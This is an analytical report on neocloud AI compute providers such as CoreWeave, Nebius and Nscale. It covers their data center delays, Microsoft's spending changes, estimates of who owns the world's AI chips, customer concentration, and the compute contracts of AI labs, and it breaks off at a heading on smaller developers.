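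Nscale has struggled to finish a planned 30 MW data center in Norway. Only 6.4 MW, about a fifth, was running in October. Wheatley mentions leaks in the cooling system, regulatory hurdles and a fire. Nscale's site in Ward County, Texas, is far larger, so the trouble in Norway raises doubts about its ability to manage that project. At the time, though, Wheatley understood that the Texas site was on schedule, along with two others that Nscale is building for Microsoft in Portugal and Norway.

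### Crusoe's pause in Cheyenne

Crusoe's Wyoming project, by contrast, had land, approvals and a power plan, but paused because it had no customer. It didn't have one until Google bought the site five months later.

No customer was waiting for this capacity, so the pause was not a missed delivery. But it shows that a developer's pipeline can be a poor guide to future supply. A project with an approved site may still lack a buyer, and the eventual buyer may set a different schedule.

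### How Microsoft responded

On October 28, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that capital spending had reached $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the figure reflected delays in capacity Microsoft expected from third parties. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said, as quoted in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

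Microsoft also cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $175 billion to $170 billion. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, linked the cut to GPU contracts that had slipped to the first half of 2027. The likely explanation is that Microsoft counts some long leases as capital spending and records them when they begin, so a supplier's delay moves that spending into 2027.

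The $5 billion cut is less than 3% of Microsoft's original forecast, and the company expects spending to grow faster when the late capacity arrives. This suggests late deliveries rather than a retreat from AI. Hood did not name the suppliers, but Aterio's analysis points to IREN and Nebius.

Reports that Microsoft was reconsidering its suppliers rest on weaker evidence. Bloomberg on November 5 and CNBC on November 6 cited unnamed people who said Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds. According to CNBC, Microsoft had not decided which ones to stop using. EconoTimes wrote that Microsoft was dropping projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign new cloud agreements, but gave no source.

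Microsoft's public statements were much milder. One spokesperson said the company combines its own data centers with leased ones and outside partners, without confirming or denying a review. In another statement, Microsoft described adjusting large infrastructure plans as circumstances change. Investors took the reports seriously anyway, and shares in IREN and Nebius each fell about 20% on November 5.

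The same week, Reuters reported that Microsoft would not use an option to rent another 700 MW from Nscale in Texas. The option was for about three times the 234 MW that Nscale first leased at Ward County, and could have brought in tens of billions of dollars. This account also relies on one unnamed person, who said that Microsoft had decided months before Nscale filed for its share sale in September, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). The existing Texas contract remains in place.

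If the dates are right, Microsoft did not turn down the Texas option in response to the delays it disclosed in October. Investors learned of several separate decisions within three weeks, which made Microsoft's change of course look more sudden than it was. The missing grid connection explains the withdrawal from Essex. Microsoft may have had other reasons for turning down the Texas option, such as price or its own building plans.

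### Nscale's planned share sale

Nscale filed confidentially in September to list its shares in New York and hoped to raise up to $3 billion as early as October. On November 6, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) still described the listing as a plan. The $35 billion in the title is probably the company's valuation, since Nscale hoped to raise far less.

Microsoft's decisions were only part of the reason Nscale missed its earliest listing date. Investors were already selling neocloud shares when the Essex news broke. CoreWeave's stock had just fallen 25% in a week, and Firmus had abandoned its listing. But Microsoft's withdrawal hurt Nscale especially, because Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts.

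The person who spoke to Reuters said the Texas decision did not reduce the $103 billion of contracts in Nscale's filing, because Nscale had never counted the option. Investors who had hoped for the extra business still had reason to lower their estimates. The same person said Nscale was negotiating with several other large customers for the remaining Texas capacity.

Nscale had also raised $3.36 billion before the planned listing, with Nvidia among the largest investors, so it can afford to wait a while. But that would not pay for everything it has promised. Equipping the 234 MW at Ward County alone would cost about $7 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion in computing hardware per gigawatt. A long delay to the listing would leave Nscale more dependent on lenders, prepayments and Nvidia.

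### Do hyperscalers' own projects slip as much?

Delays are common across the industry. ServerNews reported that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 may be delayed until 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026 builders had started work on only half of the sites due to open by the end of the year. Some of the remaining sites could still open on time, but a large data center is unlikely to be built in six months.

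Oracle, a hyperscaler, has had trouble at sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico. Gas supply problems have delayed the New Mexico campus, which is planned at 2.45 GW, and Oracle's size and money have not solved them despite several attempts to find an alternative.

Oracle is an imperfect test, though, because it relies on outside developers for its largest campuses. Amazon is a better one because it built its New Carlisle site for itself, and it brought capacity into use there faster than Crusoe did at Abilene. But a fast project can still miss its internal deadline, and hyperscalers rarely publish a delivery date for each building. A neocloud with one giant contract has to tell its shareholders when a building is late, while a hyperscaler can often move the work to another site without announcing anything.

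The available evidence does not show that neoclouds are late more often than hyperscalers. Both need the same transformers, permits and electricians. The clearer difference is how delays affect the company. Late suppliers reduced Microsoft's spending forecast by less than 3%, while a two-month delay in Texas forced IREN to postpone its main financial target, and a delay at one building in New Jersey held back Nebius's growth.

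### Removing the power bottleneck, or taking on its risk

A specialist that controls electricity that is already available can remove the power bottleneck, which saves time for customers who rent from it. Abilene had a working substation before Crusoe started construction, and IREN had the power supply from its bitcoin business. IREN's site was then short of equipment, which delayed it by months, but a new substation might have taken years.

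Nscale promised capacity at Loughton before securing the electricity to run it. DataOne avoided the wait for the grid at Vineland but had to wait for permits. In both cases the specialist took on the power risk without removing it. Microsoft could leave Loughton, but Nscale still has the site and has to find power or another use for it.

This arrangement may suit hyperscalers, which can reserve capacity from several suppliers, start paying when the machines work, and drop some of the projects that fail. The neocloud and its lenders bear most of the construction risk, unless the customer has prepaid. Intrator argued in 2025 that CoreWeave could move its equipment to another customer if a buyer withdrew. That protects a neocloud whose data center is already running, but does little for one that has ordered chips and has no power to run them.

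Even a hyperscaler cannot pass on all the risk of late delivery, because damages from a late supplier do not replace the missing computing capacity. In October, Microsoft had customers it could not serve, but it could spread its work across its own data centers and other suppliers. A young lab that had rented a single 50 MW cluster for its next model could not do that. If the cluster came six months late, the lab would have to postpone the training run or look for replacement capacity in a market where Microsoft was also short.

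## How much of the world's AI compute do these companies hold?

Neoclouds probably own between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI compute, though nobody has an exact figure. The five hyperscalers owned about 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The other 29% belonged to neoclouds, Chinese companies, a few labs and everyone else.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

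Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average chip prices to estimate how many chips each company has sold. It converts these counts into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second with Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

Dividing the chips among owners is harder. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. It then raised the hyperscalers' chip counts by a few percent, because they pay 5% to 10% less per server than neoclouds do. It assigned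 all Google-designed chips to Google and all Amazon-designed chips to Amazon. It ran the calculation many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the results varied.

The split between customers is the weakest part. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and Epoch AI had to extend them through a year in which Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before. Epoch AI also counts most chips when their maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

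The rise from 63% to 71% may be somewhat overstated. Epoch AI's records of Google's TPUs begin in 2023, a year later than its records for Nvidia. Leaving out the earlier TPUs, which all belonged to Google, lowers the hyperscalers' share in early 2024 but makes much less difference by late 2025, when those chips would have been a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, so the 71% predates a year in which CoreWeave doubled its active power.

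### What neoclouds own

CoreWeave is the only neocloud that Epoch AI measures separately. The company disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs on 360 MW at the end of 2024, but during 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity. Epoch AI estimated how many newer chips the extra 490 MW could run, and added some that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. The resulting estimate for the end of 2025 was about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the running chips would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

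CoreWeave owned roughly 5% of the world's Nvidia compute and perhaps 3% of AI compute of all kinds. The 5% estimate is based on Epoch AI's figures for xAI, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or around 3% of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022. That implies a total of about 18 million H100-equivalents.

The hyperscalers owned about 60% of Nvidia compute. Epoch AI puts roughly a quarter in a category called "Other", which excludes the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers. This category includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, as well as businesses that buy their own machines and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes Tesla, which has about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

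"Other" also includes most of what Nvidia calls sovereign AI, meaning projects that governments outside the US support to develop AI in their own countries. These projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies own most of them, so a cluster in France could be both a sovereign project and a neocloud's property. Nobody can give an exact share for neoclouds, partly because of this overlap and partly because Nvidia reports sales by broad customer group and much of its hardware passes through server makers before it reaches an owner.

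Epoch AI's estimates still allow rough limits on the neoclouds' share. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the quarter of Nvidia compute whose owners are unidentified. Neoclouds, including CoreWeave, would have about 17% of Nvidia compute if they own half of that quarter and about 30% if they own all of it. Epoch AI's estimates for the hyperscalers (60% of Nvidia compute, 71% of all AI compute) suggest that Nvidia chips make up 60% to 70% of the world total. Neoclouds would then own between 10% and 21% of AI compute. The true figure could be lower if sovereign projects and private businesses own more of the unidentified quarter than Epoch AI suspects.

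### Running and contracted power

Power figures are more recent than the chip estimates. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 GW of active power and more than 4.6 GW contracted at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes's report on its third-quarter release. A year earlier, it had about 590 MW active and 2.9 GW contracted, according to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Active power nearly tripled while contracted power grew by about 60%, so the active share of contracted power rose from 20% to 37%.

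CoreWeave's progress was uneven. It switched on nearly 500 MW in the second quarter, reaching 1.5 GW of active power, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. In the third quarter it added only about 200 MW but signed contracts for more than 900 MW. Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave then raised its revenue and profit forecasts but not its year-end forecast of 1.85 GW of active power. More than 1.3 GW of its total contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, and the company did not disclose how much of that is running.

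Nebius has contracted almost as much power as CoreWeave but appears to have only about a fifth as much running. It had 4 GW contracted in the third quarter, though its data centers will not necessarily use that much, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026). The report gives no figure for active power, but it can be estimated from revenue. Nebius took in $981 million in the quarter, or $3.9 billion at an annual rate. At the company's average of about $12 million per megawatt, that corresponds to some 330 MW, less than a tenth of what it has contracted.

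In August, Nebius raised its target for contracted power at the end of 2026 from more than 4 GW to 5 GW, and said it planned to add more than 1 GW of capacity a year from 2027 (金融界, *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会*, 2026). If it adds only a little over 1 GW a year, the full 5 GW won't be in use until about 2031.

Crusoe's contracted power rose from 4.9 GW in June to more than 6 GW in November. Much of that power will supply chips Crusoe doesn't own, because it builds many of its sites for customers that bring their own. Crusoe looks bigger than CoreWeave by contracted power, but this doesn't show that it owns more compute.

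The table compares the three companies with two campuses that hyperscalers use. Amazon and Oracle also have many other sites.

| Company or site | Running | Contracted, including what is running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Over 1.7 GW, September 2026 | Over 4.6 GW, September 2026 | Over 8 GW active by 2030 |
| Nebius | About 330 MW in the third quarter of 2026, estimated from revenue | 4 GW, third quarter of 2026 | 5 GW contracted by the end of 2026 |
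| Crusoe | Its largest site is Abilene, in the last row | Over 6 GW, November 2026 | Possible projects above 40 GW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle only | 1,037 MW of computing equipment, November 2026 | Amazon built this site for itself | 2.2 GW |
| Oracle, Abilene only | 618 MW of computing equipment, September 2026 | 1.2 GW of site power | 824 MW of computing equipment |

One Amazon campus has about 60% as much running capacity as all of CoreWeave, if CoreWeave reports only the power for its computing equipment, as Epoch AI assumes. Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, they would need almost 6 GW, more than CoreWeave has contracted for all its sites.

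Chip estimates show the same pattern. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each owned between four and seven times as much Nvidia compute as xAI, and about 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as CoreWeave. These figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### Counting a campus once

Adding up company totals gives far too large a number, because several companies can truthfully count the same campus. The table shows how much each company involved at Abilene could claim.

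| Company | Role at Abilene | What it could include in its own total | Compute it owns there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land and grid connection | 1.2 GW | None |
| Crusoe | Buildings | 1.2 GW | None |
| Oracle | Chips | 824 MW | 618 MW |
| OpenAI | User | 1.2 GW | None |
| Sum | | 4.4 GW | 618 MW |

The sum in the third column is seven times what Oracle had delivered by September 2026. Most of the error comes from counting one campus four times. The rest comes from mixing site power with the power for computing equipment, and from including two buildings that Oracle had not yet delivered.

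Counting the Abilene campus only once requires using the same layer of the business for every company. Chip ownership works best for measuring compute because a chip usually has one main owner, while land, buildings and rental contracts can involve many companies. If the count includes only computing equipment that was running on a given date, Abilene adds 618 MW to Oracle's total in September 2026 and nothing to any other company's.

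Epoch AI's chip data follow the same principle. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had about 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in September 2025, equal to 250,000 H100s, and it credits such chips to Oracle even though OpenAI uses them. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns the whole site to xAI for simplicity.

Counting planned capacity takes the same care because projects change hands. Adding OpenAI's 2025 plans for the Abilene extension to Microsoft's 2026 plans for the neighboring land could count much of that capacity twice. Similarly, Crusoe's Wyoming site no longer belonged in Crusoe's pipeline after Google bought it.

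Counting compute by ownership understates how much hyperscalers control. Microsoft, for example, provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If it also used 67% of CoreWeave's chips, crediting those chips to Microsoft would raise the hyperscalers' share of world compute by about two percentage points. Including the compute that other neoclouds supply to Microsoft and Meta would raise it further.

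### Have neoclouds made ownership less concentrated?

They had not by the end of 2025. Neoclouds grew very quickly, but the hyperscalers grew faster than the rest of the market combined.

Suppose the world had 100 units of compute in early 2024, with 63 belonging to hyperscalers and 37 to everyone else. If everyone else's compute then grew fivefold, to 185 units, the hyperscalers would need 453 units, about seven times what they started with, to reach a 71% share. Ownership could therefore have become more concentrated even if every company had expanded quickly.

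CoreWeave's own figures show how hard it is to gain share in such a market. It added 197,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and about 530,000 in 2025, or 2.7 times as many. But Nvidia's total shipments of computing power grew almost threefold, so CoreWeave's share of new Nvidia compute hardly changed.

Part of the hyperscalers' gain probably came from chips that neoclouds rarely own. Google produced TPUs in very large numbers in 2025, and Amazon expanded its Trainium line. Oracle also spent much more on equipment and buildings, about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, up from $11 billion in 2024.

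The balance may have started to shift since then. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led the growth in its data center sales in the quarter to January 2026. By the quarter to October 2026, the hyperscalers' share of those sales had fallen to 56%, from about two-thirds a year earlier, because sales to other customers grew faster. But Nvidia had earlier said that the hyperscalers' share was only slightly over 50% in January, which is hard to reconcile with this fall, so it may have changed how it groups its customers. Not all of the other customers are neoclouds.

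Even a real shift in sales would change ownership slowly. If the world's compute doubled and hyperscalers bought only 65% of the new chips, their share of the total would drop from 71% to 68%. Nvidia's sales also exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which could offset much of that drop.

It might be fairer to compare today's ownership with what it would have been without neoclouds. Chips were scarce, so hyperscalers would probably have bought many of the GPUs that CoreWeave and Nebius did, and the hyperscalers' share might now be well above 71%. In that sense neoclouds have slowed the concentration of ownership. But ownership is also concentrated among neoclouds. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

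## Who uses the capacity?

Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are the customers in most of the largest neocloud contracts. The main exception is the trading firm Jane Street, which will pay Crusoe roughly $13 billion over five years for GPUs and related infrastructure, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026).

### The largest contracts

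Announced contract values often mix money the customer must pay with money it might pay. For example, Bajarin puts Nebius's deal with Meta at "up to" $27 billion, which is a ceiling. The table separates ceilings from firm commitments.

| Supplier | Buyer | Firm commitment | Maximum | Known terms | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Microsoft | $17.4 billion | – | Nine blocks of capacity in New Jersey | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
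| IREN | Microsoft | $9.7 billion | – | Four buildings in Texas | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
| Nscale | Microsoft and Anthropic | About $88 billion between them | – | Includes 234 MW at Ward County, Texas, for Microsoft | Microsoft, its cloud customers and Anthropic |
| CoreWeave | Meta | About $21 billion | $14.2 billion for one agreement from 2025 | Six years for the 2025 agreement | Meta |
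| Nebius | Meta | – | $27 billion | Signed by April 2026 | Meta |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | About $22 billion | – | Includes a $6.5 billion expansion in 2025 | OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | About $3.75 billion at any time | About $44 billion | Runs to May 2029, with 90 days' notice | Anthropic |
| Crusoe | Jane Street | About $13 billion | – | Five years | Jane Street |

The terms of the 2025 agreements with Meta and OpenAI come from Parameter's *CoreWeave CRWV stock drops as third quarter beat can't offset weak outlook*. Meta's $14.2 billion agreement may overlap with its $21 billion commitment, so adding the two figures could double-count some of the total.

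SpaceX, which is not a neocloud, owns Anthropic's rival xAI and rents space in xAI's Colossus data centers to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Rent over the full term would total about $44 billion, but Anthropic is never committed to more than about three months' rent.

Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave, which it added as a supplier in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It uses clusters that Fluidstack runs as well.

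Jane Street's contract is larger than Microsoft's contract with IREN. Jane Street's works out to $2.6 billion a year, which would pay for about 100 MW at Nebius's latest prices or 220 to 260 MW at CoreWeave's average price.

Even the firm commitments depend on the supplier delivering. When CoreWeave reports its remaining contract revenue in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), it subtracts several expected losses, including credits for unavailable machines and revenue it may lose through late delivery.

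### From CoreWeave to Microsoft to OpenAI

Some neocloud capacity reaches a lab through a hyperscaler. Microsoft reportedly signed with CoreWeave in 2023 to get more GPUs for OpenAI, and each company controlled a different part of the arrangement.

CoreWeave owned and maintained the chips, but it only partly controlled the schedule because it relied on its landlords to finish the buildings. Once Microsoft had reserved the machines, CoreWeave had little say over what ran on them.

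Microsoft decided who got the machines and could assign them to OpenAI, another cloud customer or its own products. A buyer this large can also influence the hardware and the timetable. Microsoft reportedly influenced the hardware at IREN's Texas site. CoreWeave told investors that when a developer's delay held up one of its customers in 2025, the customer got a later end date and so kept the capacity for the full term.

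OpenAI chose which models to train and run on the machines it was given. But it depended on Microsoft for its place in the queue and had to ask Microsoft for a replacement if CoreWeave was late.

OpenAI has since signed with CoreWeave directly, so Microsoft cannot give that capacity to anyone else. This gives OpenAI more control over its compute, but it also has to make the payments itself. Similarly, at Abilene, Microsoft dropped out of the planned chain and OpenAI dealt with Oracle.

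Microsoft's newer contracts are harder to trace to a final user. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing. Microsoft is short of capacity, so it could be running some of Anthropic's work on machines owned by Nebius or Nscale, but this is a guess. A lab may not know or care which company owns the chips it uses.

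### Why does a hyperscaler rent?

Hyperscalers have the money to build, but they often cannot get power soon enough. Bajarin reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received 137 new requests from large users, which could demand about 140 GW by 2036. Many of these projects will probably never be built, but they still lengthen the queue. Renting from a former bitcoin miner such as IREN avoids much of the wait.

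Renting a gigawatt of compute may cost more than owning it. At CoreWeave's average price, renting costs roughly 20% to 40% more than the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates for owning and running a gigawatt. Nebius's new contracts bring in about three times the cost of owning.

But if the hardware lasts only three years, owning costs more than renting at CoreWeave's average price. A hyperscaler that doubts its chips will last may therefore be willing to pay a neocloud to take that risk.

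Hyperscalers also rent for accounting reasons. A hyperscaler that builds has to pay for the chips and the building before they earn anything. If it rents, the neocloud borrows the money and the hyperscaler can spread its payments over several years. CoreWeave's debt rose from $24.9 billion at the end of March 2026 to $46.9 billion at the end of September, and much of that money paid for equipment its customers had reserved.

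This advantage is limited because Microsoft appears to count some long leases as capital spending anyway, and customers that prepay still spend cash upfront. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of deferred revenue, most of it money that customers had paid or owed for services it had not yet provided.

Renting also lets a hyperscaler give up the capacity when the contract ends, whereas if it owned the building, it would have to find a use for it for decades. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. It expected to earn 36% of this within two years and another 39% in the two years after that, leaving only about $25 billion due after March 2030. By then, hyperscalers may have enough sites of their own to replace what they rent.

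Bajarin considers this the main long-term danger for neoclouds, because their largest customers are also the companies best able to do without them. Some customers have stayed so far. In 2025 a CoreWeave customer with more than 10,000 H100s renewed two quarters before its contract expired, at a price within 5% of the original. But chips were scarce then, and the customer might have bargained harder if it had had plenty of alternatives.

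### Why labs use several suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic need more capacity than any neocloud can supply. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. The 2027 figure is more than twice what CoreWeave has contracted at all its sites. OpenAI has therefore added Google and Amazon as suppliers, alongside Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

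A lab with several suppliers can also move some of its work when one site is late, and it can choose among different chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so it can threaten to place its next order elsewhere without first rewriting all its software.

A lab has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, which may require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. According to Sean, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows minimum payments of this kind totaling $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. That total is more than twice CoreWeave's backlog from all its customers.

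EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives a much larger total because it covers all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. The obligations due in those 12 months are therefore nearly four times that spending annualized, although not all of them are for compute.

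Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have no obligation to stay. If they left, Anthropic could stop ordering more compute, but it would still owe the minimum payments.

The shortage weakens a lab's position too. If Anthropic's $15 billion a year to SpaceX paid only for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be about $5.70 an hour for each one, more than twice the market rent for an H100. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. Anthropic agreed to the deal even though SpaceX is a competitor and can take the machines back on three months' notice, which suggests that the lab had few better choices.

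Some suppliers also have influence because they finance their customers. Zinner notes that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders. They gain when Anthropic does well, so they have reason to keep supplying it, but Anthropic would find it harder to break with one of them than with an ordinary landlord.

A lab can improve its bargaining position by building its own data centers, as Anthropic plans to do, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Even a few would give it an alternative when a rental contract comes up for renewal, but they would do little to help during the current shortage, since a new site faces the same queues for power and equipment.

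### Does CoreWeave still depend on Microsoft?

CoreWeave depends on Microsoft much less than it did in 2025. The table shows how much of its revenue came from its two largest customers. The figures for the latest two quarters are from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which draws on CoreWeave's filings.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Largest customer | Second largest | Revenue from the largest |
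|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $982 million | 72% | Under 10% | $707 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% | Under 10% | $915 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% | 20% | $935 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2,575 million | 36% | 26% | $927 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% | 24% | $1,098 million |

In these filings, CoreWeave labels its customers A, B, C and D instead of naming them. In the third quarter of 2026, Customer B was the largest, with 30%, followed by Customer A, with 24%. Customer A had 67% a year earlier, but Sean warns that the letters may refer to different companies in different periods, so the two figures may not describe the same company.

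CoreWeave seems to have kept the same letter for each customer during 2026. Revenue from Customer A in the three quarters adds up to about $2.74 billion, which matches the 33% share CoreWeave reported for the nine months, and Customer B's figures also fit. In 2025, Customer A was almost certainly Microsoft. Microsoft supplied 67% of that year's revenue, so no other company could have supplied Customer A's 70% share in the first nine months.

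If Customer A is still Microsoft, it paid CoreWeave about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $879 million a year later. Its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell mainly because other customers' payments grew quickly. Customer B's payments rose from about $416 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.1 billion in the third. Customer B is most likely Meta or OpenAI, given the size of their contracts.

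CoreWeave's backlog became less dependent on its largest customer before its revenue did. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that this customer's share of the backlog had fallen from 85% to 35% by the third quarter, with most of the drop in the first half of the year. Revenue took about another year to become as evenly spread, because CoreWeave had to build the capacity before the new customers could pay for it.

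The largest customer's share of the backlog fell even though the amount it had promised probably rose. In the first nine months of 2025, the backlog nearly quadrupled from what must have been about $15 billion to $55.6 billion. The largest customer's part would have grown from about $13 billion to more than $19 billion.

The 35% figure is now a poor guide to CoreWeave's future dependence. The company's backlog has more than doubled since September 2025, to $132.5 billion, and a few large contracts could have raised or lowered customers' shares of it. The revenue figures are more recent, but they are little help in predicting who will pay in 2028.

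Nebius's revenue is similarly concentrated. Its largest customer provided 33% of revenue, or about $324 million, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean.

### New kinds of buyer, or other giants?

At first, CoreWeave reduced its dependence on Microsoft mostly by adding other very large customers. Its backlog grew by just over $25 billion in the third quarter of 2025. New agreements with Meta and OpenAI, worth up to $20.7 billion, equaled about four-fifths of that increase. CoreWeave also signed its sixth contract with an unnamed hyperscaler that quarter.

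Existing customers accounted for about 90% of the $2.3 billion rise in CoreWeave's revenue between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the filing that Sean cites. Two customers still provided 54% of revenue in the latest quarter.

But CoreWeave's revenue from customers that each provided less than 10% of the total grew from about $450 million (33% of revenue) in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.68 billion (46%) a year later. Some of these customers could be very large companies, since a customer could pay more than $350 million in the latest quarter and still fall below 10%.

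The newer customers that CoreWeave cited in 2025 included the security company CrowdStrike, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several smaller model developers. The number of customers that had paid CoreWeave more than $100 million in the previous 12 months had tripled in a year. CoreWeave did not give the number, so the increase may have been from a very low base.

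Jane Street is the best evidence of a new kind of large buyer, because few companies other than hyperscalers and AI labs have spent so much on rented chips. If other financial firms, drug makers or manufacturers sign contracts of this size, neoclouds will depend much less on hyperscalers and labs. Those contracts would still not add frontier developers, because such firms mostly want computing for their own business.

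### How much of the world's compute do the labs use?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers own most of those chips, according to the ownership figures.

The estimate is best for OpenAI, which published its total power capacity of 1.9 GW. Epoch AI combined that figure with the likely mix of Nvidia chips to get about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it divided the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a similar answer.

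Anthropic's figure is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, and Amazon's Indiana campus alone had about 500,000 H100-equivalents for the company. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic probably had at least a million in total. It estimated that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, based on the two Colossus sites plus an allowance for smaller data centers.

The three labs' figures add up to roughly 3.3 or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were still in boxes or waiting for power. If chips took three months to enter service, about 16 million were working, and the labs used about 21% of them. If they took six months, about 12 million were working, and the labs' share was 28%.

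Epoch AI describes the estimate as more tentative than its usual data. The estimate also leaves out the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Including these chips could raise the estimate by as much as five percentage points. OpenAI receives some of the revenue from this use but does not run the machines, so it is debatable whose compute it is.

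Google and Meta also train frontier models. Epoch AI's rough guess is that their AI labs used about half of the parent companies' chips, or 15% of the world total. If so, all five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

Most of the remaining chips already had other uses, so a new developer has less compute to rent than it might seem. It has to outbid Meta's advertising business as well as OpenAI.

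The leading labs are also taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and kept growing at that rate relative to the world, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. It offers this as an illustration, since the labs could continue at that pace only if supply grew much faster.

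Neoclouds can meet only part of this demand. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Even if CoreWeave rented all the power it expects to have active by then to those two labs, it would supply less than a fifth of their combined capacity.

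## Has rented compute produced new frontier developers?

Renting compute has helped several young companies train large AI models, but none of the new Western developers is close to the leaders yet. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. By November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 65.

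Most of the smaller developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The two best models with published weights, both from China, scored 32 in October. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored 36.

### Five smaller developers

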